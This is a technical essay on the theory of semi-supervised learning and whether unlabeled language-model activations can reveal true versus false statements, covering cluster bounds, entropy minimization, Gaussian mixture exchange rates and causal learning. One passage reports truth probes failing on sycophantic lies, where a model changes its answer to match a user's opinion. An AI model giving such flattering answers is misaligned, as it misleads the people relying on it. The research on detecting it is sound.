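A cluster that contains half of all solutions, every one of them correct, has $\delta_j = 0.5$. If only three quarters of them are correct throughout the cluster, $\delta_j$ is 0.25. When the learner knows $p(x)$ exactly, its expected excess error inside the clusters is at most

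$$2\sum_j \delta_j\, e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}.$$

The bound is exponential because a vote is wrong only if the random sample of labels has a different majority from the cluster, and the probability of that falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

For two equally common clusters, with all solutions within a cluster sharing a label, the bound falls below 5% at 30 labels, which First Proof's reviewers could supply in a single meeting. Five labels would be enough in this case, since a vote can fail only if all five land in the same cluster. If a quarter of the solutions in each cluster have the minority label, the bound needs 96 labels to fall below 5%. It covers only the error beyond that of the best classifier, which still misjudges that quarter.

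A learner that has to estimate $p(x)$ from $m$ unlabeled inputs has a second error term, which shrinks like $m^{-\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ depends on the smoothness of the density and the number of dimensions. This term doesn't depend on the number of labels, $n$, so adding labels won't reduce it.

Rigollet counts only errors inside the clusters. The cluster assumption doesn't restrict labels in the sparse region, so error there shrinks only at ordinary supervised rates, between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$. Even if the sparse region holds only 1% of the probability, its error eventually makes up most of the total because it shrinks more slowly. Rigollet suggests that, when labels are scarce, a classifier might decline to classify inputs outside the clusters. This could be a serious restriction for long solutions, since a proof with an unusual idea may well produce an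 activation far from the others.

Lowering $\lambda$ brings more inputs into the clusters, but it also strengthens the assumption, because clusters that were separate may merge and then have to share a label. Rigollet leaves the choice of $\lambda$ to the user. Using labels to check how low $\lambda$ can go would give much worse bounds.

### When unlabeled data reveals the clusters

The vote is useful only if unlabeled data reveals clusters that the labeled examples don't. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when this happens. In their setting, inputs lie in the $d$-dimensional unit cube. Each cluster is a connected region where the density stays above some minimum and drops sharply at the edge. The margin $\eta$ is the width of the narrowest gap between clusters or of the thinnest cluster, whichever is smaller.

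Their learner connects two points if a chain of closely spaced unlabeled inputs leads from one to the other and the estimated density changes smoothly along the chain. Within a cluster, such chains exist once the inputs are packed closely enough. Between clusters, no chain can cross a gap wider than its steps. Since $m$ points in $d$ dimensions are typically about $m^{-1/d}$ apart, the method recovers the clusters, except very near their edges, when

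$$\eta > C\left(\frac{(\log m)^2}{m}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Singh and colleagues later corrected their definition of the margin and the rule for connecting points, which left the main results unchanged.

Labeled inputs can reveal clusters too, but they are farther apart, at about $n^{-1/d}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Singh and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Arrangement of the clusters | Labels alone | With unlabeled data | Does it help? |
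|---|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than $n^{-1/d}$ | Reveal the clusters | Reveals them too | No |
| Gap between $m^{-1/d}$ and $n^{-1/d}$ | Miss them | Reveals them | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than $m^{-1/d}$ | Miss them | Misses them | No |
| Overlap wider than $m^{-1/d}$ | Blur them together | Reveals them | Yes |

Overlapping clusters can be easier to detect than nearly touching ones, because their densities add up and the total jumps at the edge of the overlap.

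When unlabeled data helps, it can greatly reduce classification error. If a narrow gap separates two clusters, the error of a learner that finds the clusters falls exponentially in the number of labels $n$, while a supervised learner's error falls only like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. But the number of unlabeled inputs $m$ must also grow exponentially in $n$. Each halving of the error takes a fixed number of extra labels and roughly $2^d$ times as many unlabeled inputs, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

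For any fixed gap, the advantage is temporary, because the labeled inputs eventually become dense enough to reveal the clusters by themselves. Göpfert and colleagues wouldn't count it as a better learning rate, since their standard fixes the set of problems while the number of labels grows. Wide overlaps do meet that standard. Singh and colleagues prove a faster rate for predicting numbers in that case, provided that the number of unlabeled examples, $m$, is much larger than $n^{2d}$. With 100 labels in ten dimensions, that requires far more than $10^{40}$ unlabeled examples.

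### Why a surface alone adds little

High dimension is less of an obstacle when inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, but a supervised learner can adapt to that surface without unlabeled data. *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2007) shows how this works for predicting a number that varies smoothly with the input.

A standard method predicts the value at $x$ by fitting a simple function to the labeled points within a distance $h$. More distant points are less relevant, so including them adds a squared error of order $h^4$. Chance adds a second squared error, which grows as $h$ shrinks because there are fewer points to average over. On a surface of dimension $d$, the number of labeled points within distance $h$ is proportional to $nh^d$, whatever the dimension $D$ of the surrounding space, so this second error is of order $1/(nh^d)$. The two errors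 balance when $h$ is about $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and the total squared error is then of order $n^{-4/(4+d)}$.

If the data lie on a surface of dimension $d = 10$, halving the error takes about 11 times as many labels. Without any such surface, in a space of dimension $D = 4{,}096$, it would take $2^{1025}$ times as many. The method needs only the right $h$, not the shape of the surface. Lafferty and Wasserman choose $h$ by splitting the labeled data in two, fitting the function on one half with an $h$ suited to each possible dimension, and keeping the fit that best predicts the other half. They prove that this procedure achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for surfaces of at least four dimensions.

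Lafferty and Wasserman also examined a popular technique that links nearby inputs, labeled or not, and penalizes predictions that differ across a link. Even with unlabeled points added, it has the same convergence rate as the ordinary method. They concluded that the standard explanations for semi-supervised methods' success on many practical problems were wrong.

Unlabeled data does help under stronger assumptions about how the target varies with $p(x)$. If the learner averages the labels within each dense region, the squared error in region $j$ is of order

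$$\frac{1}{n\pi_j} + s_j^2\,\xi_j^2,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the region's probability, $s_j$ is the steepest slope of the target inside it, and $\xi_j$ is its diameter. The second term explains the row of a thousand activations. A gentle slope over a long region can do as much damage as a steep one over a short region.

The analysis also assumes that, for a given input, whether it gets labeled doesn't depend on what the label would be. Lafferty and Wasserman call this assumption crucial and rarely discussed. A panel that finishes grading correct proofs but gives up on subtly wrong ones could easily violate it.

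### Entropy minimization

Finding clusters by estimating a density is rarely practical with thousands of dimensions. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed a way to look for a low-density boundary without estimating $p(x)$. Their classifier outputs a probability $f_k(x)$ for each label $k$, and training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\beta\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(f(x_j)), \qquad H(f)=-\sum_k f_k\log f_k.$$

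The first sum rewards the classifier for giving high probability to the known labels. The second is the entropy of its predictions on unlabeled inputs, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 99% has 0.06. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the unlabeled data counts.

A penalty on large weights keeps the classifier from switching abruptly from one label to the other, so every boundary has a band of undecided predictions around it. The entropy penalty is smallest when few inputs fall into this band, so training moves the boundary toward a sparse region. Without the weight penalty, the classifier could become confident everywhere by making the band extremely thin, even in the middle of a cluster. Grandvalet and Bengio also show that self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own confident pseudolabels, is a version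 of this method with $\beta = 1$.

They tested it on two bell-shaped clouds in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labels and up to a hundred times as many unlabeled points. Averaged over all settings, the error was 14.1%. The same classifier had an error of 14.9% when trained on the labeled points alone and 10.4% when it had every label. Most of the benefit came when the clouds were well separated.

They then kept the two clouds but changed the labels so that the true boundary cut each cloud through the middle. A standard method that models each label as one cloud got steadily worse as they added unlabeled points. Entropy minimization did about as well as ordinary supervised learning, but only because they chose $\beta$ by checking predictions against held-out labels. This pushed $\beta$ close to zero, so the unlabeled data had almost no influence.

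Label-free elicitation has no such safeguard. Low entropy shows that a classifier is confident, but it can be just as confident about the wrong distinction. Without the labeled term, a classifier that marks every solution as correct with complete confidence gets a perfect score. In a less artificial example, Grandvalet and Bengio tried to recognize seven facial expressions in 375 photographs, a tenth of them labeled. A method that spreads labels between similar pictures had an error of 64%, compared with 54% for a classifier that ignored the unlabeled pictures. They suggest that similar pictures often showed the same person rather than the same expression.

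### Do true and false statements form clusters?

Clustering activations can find truth only if true and false statements lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. Topics, sentence forms and other features must not produce wider gaps. Labels on one topic carry over to another only if true and false statements are arranged similarly across topics.

Many studies test only whether a truth direction exists, meaning a direction along which a linear probe gives true statements higher scores than false ones. This is a weaker condition than a low-density boundary between the two groups. The studies often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and size, their combined density has a dip between the peaks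 only when the AUROC exceeds about 0.92. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 has found real information, but the unlabeled activations would have only a single peak along its direction.

True and false statements about simple facts separate clearly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", that differ in little besides their truth. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the LLaMA-2 language model, the top two directions separated true statements from false ones. Probes also transfer to other kinds of statements, and the direction they find reflects more than word choice. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's probes reached an accuracy of 0.97 when trained on comparisons of numbers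 and tested on Spanish translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49.

However, the separation depends on the statements varying little in other ways. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applied principal component analysis to a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Statements about cities formed two clear clusters, but true and false statements overlapped at every layer in two collections of more varied claims.

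Negation can also create a sparse boundary that does not separate true statements from false ones. *Truth is universal* describes a two-dimensional plane of activations in which true and false statements separate. A general truth direction tracks truth for both ordinary and negated statements, while a second direction tracks it for ordinary statements and reverses for negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that each direction accounts for about a third of the truth-related variation at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. If the four combinations of true or false and ordinary or negated each form a cloud, the clouds sit at the corners of a rough square. Two equally sparse cuts divide the square in half, but only one separates true from false. In the middle layers, the general truth direction becomes dominant.

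Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, true and false statements formed clearly separate clusters. When the model had to count how many of five cities lie in a given country, the clusters almost completely merged, even in the two-dimensional view that used the trained probe's direction. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, so training on labels made it possible to distinguish true from false statements where clustering would probably have failed. True and false sums with one operation also formed separate clusters, but those with two or three operations were increasingly mixed.

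These models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the study didn't check whether they could answer the harder questions themselves. Larger models might form clean clusters for counting and arithmetic. But a long solution to an open problem is likely to be near the limit of what any model reading it can handle, which is where the clusters broke down in these experiments.

When statements come from different tasks, the clusters mostly reflect the task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations as models answered questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and mathematics. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the pattern is essentially the one in the algebra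 and geometry example. The contrast pairs that Canavan and colleagues use should cancel much of what depends only on the topic, since both copies of a statement share its topic. Azizian and colleagues mapped the activations of single answers, so their map doesn't show how much contrast pairs would help.

Researchers disagree about whether different tasks share a truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on different tasks usually point in quite different directions and transfer poorly, except between similar tasks such as two trivia datasets. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared three tasks in five models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most values were between −0.17 and 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31.

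*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to interpret these angles cautiously. Activations vary substantially in only a small fraction of their dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly in the others and still make the same predictions. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%.

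In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match a user's opinion. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that training on all seven of their tasks came close to training on each task separately, while leaving out the target task greatly reduced performance. Both studies show that a direction can work across many domains, but researchers needed labels from each domain to find it.

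### Gaps in thousands of dimensions

High dimension makes the margin condition of Singh and colleagues very demanding. Without constants and logarithms, the typical spacing between points in a cube with sides of length 1 is:

| Dimensions | With 100 labeled points | With 1,000,000 unlabeled points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.871 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

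Unlabeled data helps with separate clusters only when the width of the gap between them lies between the two values in a given row. In two dimensions that range is wide, but in 4,096 dimensions it is very narrow, and the gap would have to be nearly as wide as the cube. The constant $C$ also grows with the square root of the dimension, so the condition may require a gap wider than the cube.

Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they study effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. This helps, but perhaps not enough, because filling a 100-dimensional cube with points half a side apart takes $2^{100}$ points, or about $10^{30}$. Rigollet's error term for estimating the clusters also shrinks slowly in high dimensions. For a typical density with two derivatives, halving the term takes 8 times as many unlabeled inputs in two dimensions and $2^{52}$ times as many in 100.

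These figures apply to clusters of almost any shape, including ones that wind around one another. Assuming a simpler shape reduces the data needed. Grandvalet and Bengio's clouds had 50 dimensions, but a few hundred unlabeled points were enough to help because a flat boundary could separate the clouds. The evidence for truth directions makes a flat boundary a reasonable assumption, at least for simple facts.

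But a flat boundary through a sparse region is easy to find by accident. If a model with 4,096-dimensional activations read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, a linear probe could, barring exact coincidences, divide the activations into any two groups with an empty gap between them, whether the manuscripts were split by correctness, by length, or at random. Requiring the widest possible gap would narrow the choice, but the result would then depend on which feature spreads the activations farthest apart.

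## How many labels an unlabeled example is worth

Suppose correct solutions form one bell-shaped cloud of activations and incorrect solutions form another of the same shape. This assumption is much stronger than the cluster assumption, and it lets us quantify how much each unlabeled solution contributes. The information theorist Thomas Cover posed the question, which Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1994) phrase in *The Complexity of Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* as "How many unlabeled examples is one labeled example worth?" For two such clouds, theorists now know the answer up to constant and logarithmic factors.

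### Two overlapping clouds

Let half of all solutions be correct, and let a solution with label $y$ have the activation

$$x = y\beta + \text{noise},$$

where $\beta$ is an unknown vector in $d$ dimensions and the noise is Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. Correct solutions then have their center at $\beta$ and incorrect ones at $-\beta$. The length of $\beta$, written $s$, measures how far apart the clouds are. The best classifier predicts "correct" whenever $\beta \cdot x$ is positive. It is wrong 16% of the time when $s = 1$, 31% when $s = 0.5$ and 46% when $s = 0.1$.

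We can estimate $\beta$ from the variance of unlabeled activations. In any direction perpendicular to $\beta$, the two centers coincide, so only the noise contributes and the variance is 1. Along $\beta$, half the activations vary around $s$ and the other half around $-s$, which adds $s^2$. For any unit vector $v$, the variance is $1 + (v\cdot\beta)^2$. The direction of greatest variance, which principal component analysis finds, is therefore the direction of $\beta$, and the variance along it exceeds 1 by $s^2$. The sign of $\beta$ remains unknown, because $\beta$ and $-\beta$ produce the same $p(x)$.

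If the shape of the clouds is known, a learner can find the boundary this way even when $s$ is below 1. Low-density separation fails there because the clouds merge into a single peak.

### Labels that only name the clouds

In 1995, Castelli and Cover studied the most favorable case, in which, as Mey and Loog explain, the learner has unlimited unlabeled data and $p(x)$ determines the two clouds uniquely. The learner then needs labels only to decide which cloud is which, and its excess error falls like $e^{-Dn}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $D$ depends on how much the clouds overlap. In the two-cloud example, $D = s^2/2$.

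To tell which cloud is which, we can project each labeled activation onto the known direction, reverse the sign for incorrect solutions, and take the average. This average has mean $s$ or $-s$, depending on which way the direction points, and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bringing the chance of swapping the two clouds below 5% takes 11 labels when $s = 0.5$ and 271 when $s = 0.1$.

In 1996, Castelli and Cover dropped the assumption of unlimited unlabeled data. Their learner knows the shape and position of both clouds but not how common each one is. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect* (Sinha and Belkin, 2007) gives the learner's excess error as the sum of two terms, one of order $1/m$ for $m$ unlabeled inputs and one that falls like $e^{-Dn}$ for $n$ labels. Labels are exponentially more valuable in the sense that halving the first term takes twice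 as many unlabeled inputs, while halving the second takes only a fixed number of extra labels.

Ratsaby and Venkatesh's learner also has to find the centers of the clouds. The number of unlabeled examples that one label is worth grows polynomially with the dimension if the clouds are known to be Gaussian, and exponentially if the learner has to estimate their shape as well.

These large values apply only to the first few labels. Once the learner knows which class each cloud belongs to, more labels can only help it locate the boundary more precisely, and unlabeled data can do that too.

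Still, naming the clusters can limit accuracy in practice. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, a chapter of the 2006 textbook, describes sorting messages from five computing newsgroups using 3,000 unlabeled messages and ten labeled ones. The standard method, expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which cluster each input belongs to and re-estimating the clusters, was 58% accurate. A more thorough search found clusters that fit the messages better, but it matched some clusters to the wrong newsgroups and was only 51% accurate. With every cluster matched correctly, its accuracy would have been 67%.

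### The exchange rate

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, worked out what labeled and unlabeled data can achieve together. For a known separation $s$ of at most 1, the best possible worst-case excess error is of order

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,\min\left\{s,\ \frac{d}{s\,n + s^3 m}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first factor is always between 0.6 and 1. The $s$ inside the braces is roughly the excess error of guessing, so the second term matters only when there is enough data to do better than that.

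The denominator equals $s(n + s^2 m)$, so one unlabeled point counts as about $s^2$ labeled ones. That is about one label when $s = 1$, a quarter of a label when $s = 0.5$ and a hundredth when $s = 0.1$.

The factor $s^2$ comes from the difference in how the learner estimates $\beta$ from each kind of data. With labels, the learner can estimate $\beta$ directly by multiplying each activation by its label and averaging the results, so the signal has size $s$. Without labels, $\beta$ affects only the variance, and the signal has size $s^2$. The noise per example is similar in both cases, and the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal. The learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to $1/s^2$ with labels and $1/s^4$ without them, which makes an unlabeled example worth about $s^2$ labels.

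This suggests that unlabeled statements could help even where clusters have merged. In the counting task that Poulis and colleagues studied, the trained probe's AUROC of 0.82 would correspond to $s \approx 0.65$ in the two-cloud model, where each unlabeled statement would be worth about 0.4 labels.

The formula also limits what a learner can gain by combining the two kinds of data. The sum $n + s^2 m$ is at most twice the larger of its two terms, so, logarithmic factors aside, using both can improve on the better source alone by only a constant factor. Țifrea and colleagues show that a simple switching algorithm achieves the optimal rate:

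1. If $s$ is no larger than both $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $(d/m)^{1/4}$, neither source is informative enough, and the algorithm guesses.
2. Otherwise, if $s^2 m$ is at most $n$, it uses the labeled data and ignores the rest.
3. Otherwise, it finds the boundary from unlabeled data and uses the labels only to name the two sides.

Țifrea and colleagues conclude that no method has a better rate than both the best supervised method and the best method that uses labels only for naming. For a fixed $s$, unlabeled data still improves on the supervised rate whenever $m$ grows faster than $n$, a condition Göpfert and colleagues had shown to be necessary.

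But constant factors can matter in practice. The switching algorithm never uses both labeled and unlabeled data to place the boundary, and it requires $s$ as an input. Țifrea and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the supervised and unsupervised classifiers. On two-dimensional clouds, with 20 labels and 2,000 unlabeled points, the average had a lower error than either classifier at every separation they tested. The gain over the better classifier was largest at moderate separations. Averaging also helped on real data, including pairs of handwritten digits and tabular data from ecology, chemistry and finance.

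In theory, the ideal average at most halves the squared error in estimating $\beta$, which happens when the two estimates are equally accurate. If one is far more accurate than the other, averaging them helps little.

### A million ungraded solutions

Suppose a researcher has 200 graded solutions and a million ungraded ones, with $d = 100$ and $s = 0.5$. Averaging the 200 labeled activations gives a probe that is wrong about 39% of the time. The ungraded solutions are worth about 250,000 labels, and a probe along their direction of greatest variance has an error within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the best possible 30.9%. About 11 labels are enough to tell reliably which side of that probe corresponds to correct solutions, and the other 189 make almost no difference.

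Țifrea and colleagues guarantee their rate only if there is enough unlabeled data. Among other conditions, $m$ must be at least of order $d\log(dm)/s^6$, which is about 118,000 here. A million points meet this condition, but not the detailed proof's requirement of at least $(160/s)^2 d$ points, or about 10 million. The figure of 250,000 is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee, though the constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

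At $s = 0.1$, a million ungraded solutions would be worth 10,000 labels by the same formula, but the condition now requires about 1.8 billion unlabeled points. The limit on what any method can achieve still holds, so the ungraded solutions could be worth at most roughly 10,000 labels, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a method can reach that value.

The direction of greatest variance would be nearly useless here. The true variance along $\beta$ is 1.01, but in a sample of a million points from pure noise, the direction that happens to vary most has a variance of about 1.02. The correct direction begins to stand out only when $m$ exceeds roughly $d/s^4$, which is a million here, so the switching algorithm's answer would be little better than a guess. Even a researcher who knew the direction would, with 200 labels, mix up the two sides 8% of the time.

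The exchange rate doesn't depend on the dimension, but the amount of data needed does. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the numbers are:

| $s$ | $d$ | Most that a million unlabeled points can be worth | Unlabeled points before $\beta$ stands out, $d/s^4$ | Order required by the theorem, $d\log(dm)/s^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 250,000 labels | 1,600 | 118,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 labels | 1 million | 1.8 billion |
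| 0.5 | 4,096 | 250,000 labels | 66,000 | 5.8 million |
| 0.1 | 4,096 | 10,000 labels | 41 million | 91 billion |

In the third row, a million points are too few to meet the theorem's condition but well past the number at which $\beta$ stands out from the noise. The usual formula for how accurately principal component analysis finds a direction in high dimensions gives an error of about 32%, close to the best possible. With 200 labels alone, the error would be 48%, so unlabeled data helps much more here than in 100 dimensions.

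A million long solutions are hard to get, though. With only the 722 manuscripts from OpenAI's October release and $d = 4{,}096$, the direction would begin to stand out only if $s$ exceeded about 1.5, which puts the centers of the clouds more than three standard deviations apart. If the activations effectively vary in only 100 dimensions, as the estimate by Ying and colleagues suggests, an $s$ of about 0.6 would be enough.

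### When only a few features matter

Labels and unlabeled data can complement each other better when the clouds differ in only a few of the $d$ features and the learner has limited computing time. In 2024, Azar and Nadler identified a range of such sparse problems where a fast algorithm that combines both kinds of data finds an accurate classifier, while fast algorithms that use only one kind fail.

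The labels can be too few to identify the relevant features but still enough to rule out most of the irrelevant ones. If they narrow 4,096 features to 100 without losing a relevant one, the number of unlabeled points needed before $\beta$ stands out at $s = 0.5$ drops from about 66,000 to 1,600.

This doesn't contradict the limit that Țifrea and colleagues proved, which applies even with unlimited computing time and doesn't assume sparsity. Azar and Nadler proved that the combined algorithm works, but their conclusion that fast algorithms fail with only one kind of data depends on the low-degree likelihood hardness conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if no test based on low-degree polynomials of the data can detect a pattern, no polynomial-time algorithm can. If the conjecture is wrong for these problems, a fast algorithm that uses only one kind of data might also succeed.

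### Unlabeled examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, Liu and Yang (2026) studied prompts with a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, where each class's examples come from its own Gaussian distribution.

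They designed a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that runs a version of EM. It first estimates the center of each class by averaging its labeled examples. At each later step, it estimates how likely each unlabeled example is to belong to each class and moves the centers accordingly. It adds the new centers to its input before the next step, much as a language model writes out intermediate reasoning.

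With enough labels for a good first estimate and enough steps, the squared error of the centers is at most of order $1/(n + m^{1/4})$. In this guarantee, a million unlabeled examples count only as much as 32 labeled ones, while in the two-cloud example with $s = 0.5$ they are worth about 250,000 labels. Most of the difference probably comes from the proof technique rather than from EM, since Liu and Yang's result is only an upper bound on the error.

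Liu and Yang also proved that training the first layer leads to this solution if the other three layers are fixed in advance. In their experiments, the transformer had to separate three classes in three dimensions with five labeled examples. Its accuracy rose as they increased the unlabeled examples from 1 to 10 and then 20, especially when the clouds overlapped less. These results show that a transformer can learn from unlabeled examples in this way, but not that a pretrained language model does so when its prompt contains ungraded proofs.

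### When the clouds have another shape

Real activations don't have equal noise in every direction. Suppose the difference between algebra and geometry raises the variance in one direction to 2, while correctness at $s = 0.5$ raises the variance along $\beta$ to only 1.25. With more unlabeled data, the estimated direction of greatest variance will converge to the topic direction, and if topic is unrelated to correctness, a classifier that uses it will be no better than guessing. Rescaling the activations to have variance 1 in every direction wouldn't help, because it would also remove the extra variance along $\beta$.

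Smaller departures from the assumed shape do less harm. Sinha and Belkin studied clouds that differ from the assumed ones by a small amount $\epsilon$. The first labels still reduce the excess error exponentially, but only until it reaches order $\epsilon$. More unlabeled data doesn't lower this limit. To reduce the error further, the learner has to drop the assumption and rely on labels, and the error then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

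Unlabeled data can also make a classifier worse. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo explain why for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed data most probable. If a fraction $\lambda$ of a very large dataset has labels, the method chooses the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid\theta)].$$

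The first term measures how well $\theta$ describes the inputs together with their labels, and the second measures how well it describes the inputs alone. The same $\theta$ maximizes both if the model can represent the true distribution, but otherwise different values may maximize them. Adding unlabeled data reduces $\lambda$ and moves the solution toward the $\theta$ that best describes $p(x)$, which may give a worse classifier.

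This can happen even when most of the model is right. In one of their examples, the learner knows the center of each of two classes and the variance of each feature, and only has to estimate how common each class is. Its single mistake is to ignore a correlation between two features in one class. It can still get the right proportion by counting labeled examples, but with unlabeled data it adjusts the proportion to make up for the missing correlation, which moves the boundary farther from the best position.

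Whether unlabeled data helps can also depend on the number of labels. In *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cozman and Cohen (2006) trained a classifier on the Adult dataset of census records. The classifier assumed that features are independent within each class. Adding unlabeled records could reduce its error when it had 30 labels, but increased its error when it had many more labels.

Cozman and colleagues suggest treating such an increase in error as a warning that the model is wrong, and say that a few hundred well-chosen labels may be worth more than thousands of unlabeled examples. But they consistently found that unlabeled data tends to help when there are many features and few labels. Then a classifier's error comes mostly from chance variation in the sample, and unlabeled data can reduce that error by more than a wrong model adds. A probe trained on 200 graded solutions in 4,096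 dimensions is such a case. In the two-cloud example with $s = 0.5$, it is wrong 48% of the time, so unlabeled data can't make it much less accurate.

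## Causal direction between truth and activations

Clusters, sparse boundaries and bell-shaped clouds are ways $p(x)$ could be related to the labeling rule $p(y \mid x)$, but they don't explain why the two should be related. Seeger argued that unlabeled data is useless when beliefs about the two are independent, but his argument doesn't settle when independence is a reasonable assumption. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues proposed in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that this depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the reverse.

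### From causes to effects and back

In a causal task, a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as disease risk from smoking habits. In an anticausal task, it predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7, for example, produces the image.

For causal tasks, the argument runs as follows:

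1. The input $x$ causes the label $y$, and no hidden factor causes both.
2. The data therefore arises in two stages. One process produces inputs with distribution $p(x)$, and a mechanism then turns each input into a label according to $p(y \mid x)$.
3. The mechanism is independent of the process that supplies its inputs, so $p(x)$ contains no information about $p(y \mid x)$, and vice versa.
4. A better estimate of $p(x)$ therefore doesn't improve the estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, and unlabeled inputs are useless for learning the labeling rule.

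Step 3 is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which allows inputs and labels to be statistically dependent. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 30%. If 20% of people smoke in one town and 60% in another, a larger share of the second town falls ill, but the risks for smokers and non-smokers are the same in both. We couldn't learn either risk by counting the smokers in each town.

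In an anticausal task, the independent parts are $p(y)$, which gives how common each label is, and $p(x \mid y)$, the mechanism that turns labels into inputs. The unlabeled data and the labeling rule both depend on these parts:

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x \mid y), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}.$$

This is why $p(x)$ may contain information about the labeling rule. Suppose a researcher knows from labeled patients that a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. The researcher can then work out what a positive result means in a new town without any new labels. If 18% of residents test positive, about 10% of residents must be ill, and a positive result means a 50% chance of illness. If 42% test positive, 40% must be ill, and a positive result means an 86% chance.

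However, the argument shows only that unlabeled data may help in anticausal tasks. Without the labeled patients, the researcher couldn't rule out that the test is worthless and comes out positive for 18% of sick and healthy patients alike. To learn the rule from $p(x)$, we need to know more about the parts that make up $p(x)$, for example that each label forms its own cluster.

### A proof for increasing curves

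Schölkopf and colleagues presented their idea as a hypothesis. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, proved a version of it for a simple setting, where a cause $c$ and an effect $e$ both lie between 0 and 1, and $e = g(c)$ for some increasing function $g$. They defined independence as zero correlation between the slope of $g$ and the density of the causes, $\mathrm{Cov}[g', p_C] = 0$.

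Therefore, unless $g$ is a straight line, the slope of its inverse, which maps effects back to causes, is positively correlated with the density of the effects. Where $g$ is nearly flat, it maps a wide range of causes to a narrow range of effects, so the effects are dense and the inverse is steep. The density of the effects thus provides some information about the inverse, although the density of the causes provides none about $g$.

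For a numerical example, divide the range of causes into quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of causes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope of $g$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Density of the resulting effects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Slope of the inverse function | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The top two rows are uncorrelated, but the bottom two rise and fall together.

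The learner sees some points on a curve $f$ and has to predict the next one. A supervised learner connects the known points with straight lines. The semi-supervised learner also makes its curve steeper where inputs are dense, by an amount that depends on a weight $s$. Over an endless series of predictions, a weighted sum of the squared errors comes to

$$\mathrm{Var}(f') - 2s\,\mathrm{Cov}[f', p_X] + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_X).$$

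In the example, a weight of $s = 0.5$ halves this total from 0.33 to 0.17 when the learner predicts causes from effects. When it predicts effects from causes, the covariance is zero, and the same weight raises the total from 0.25 to 0.31.

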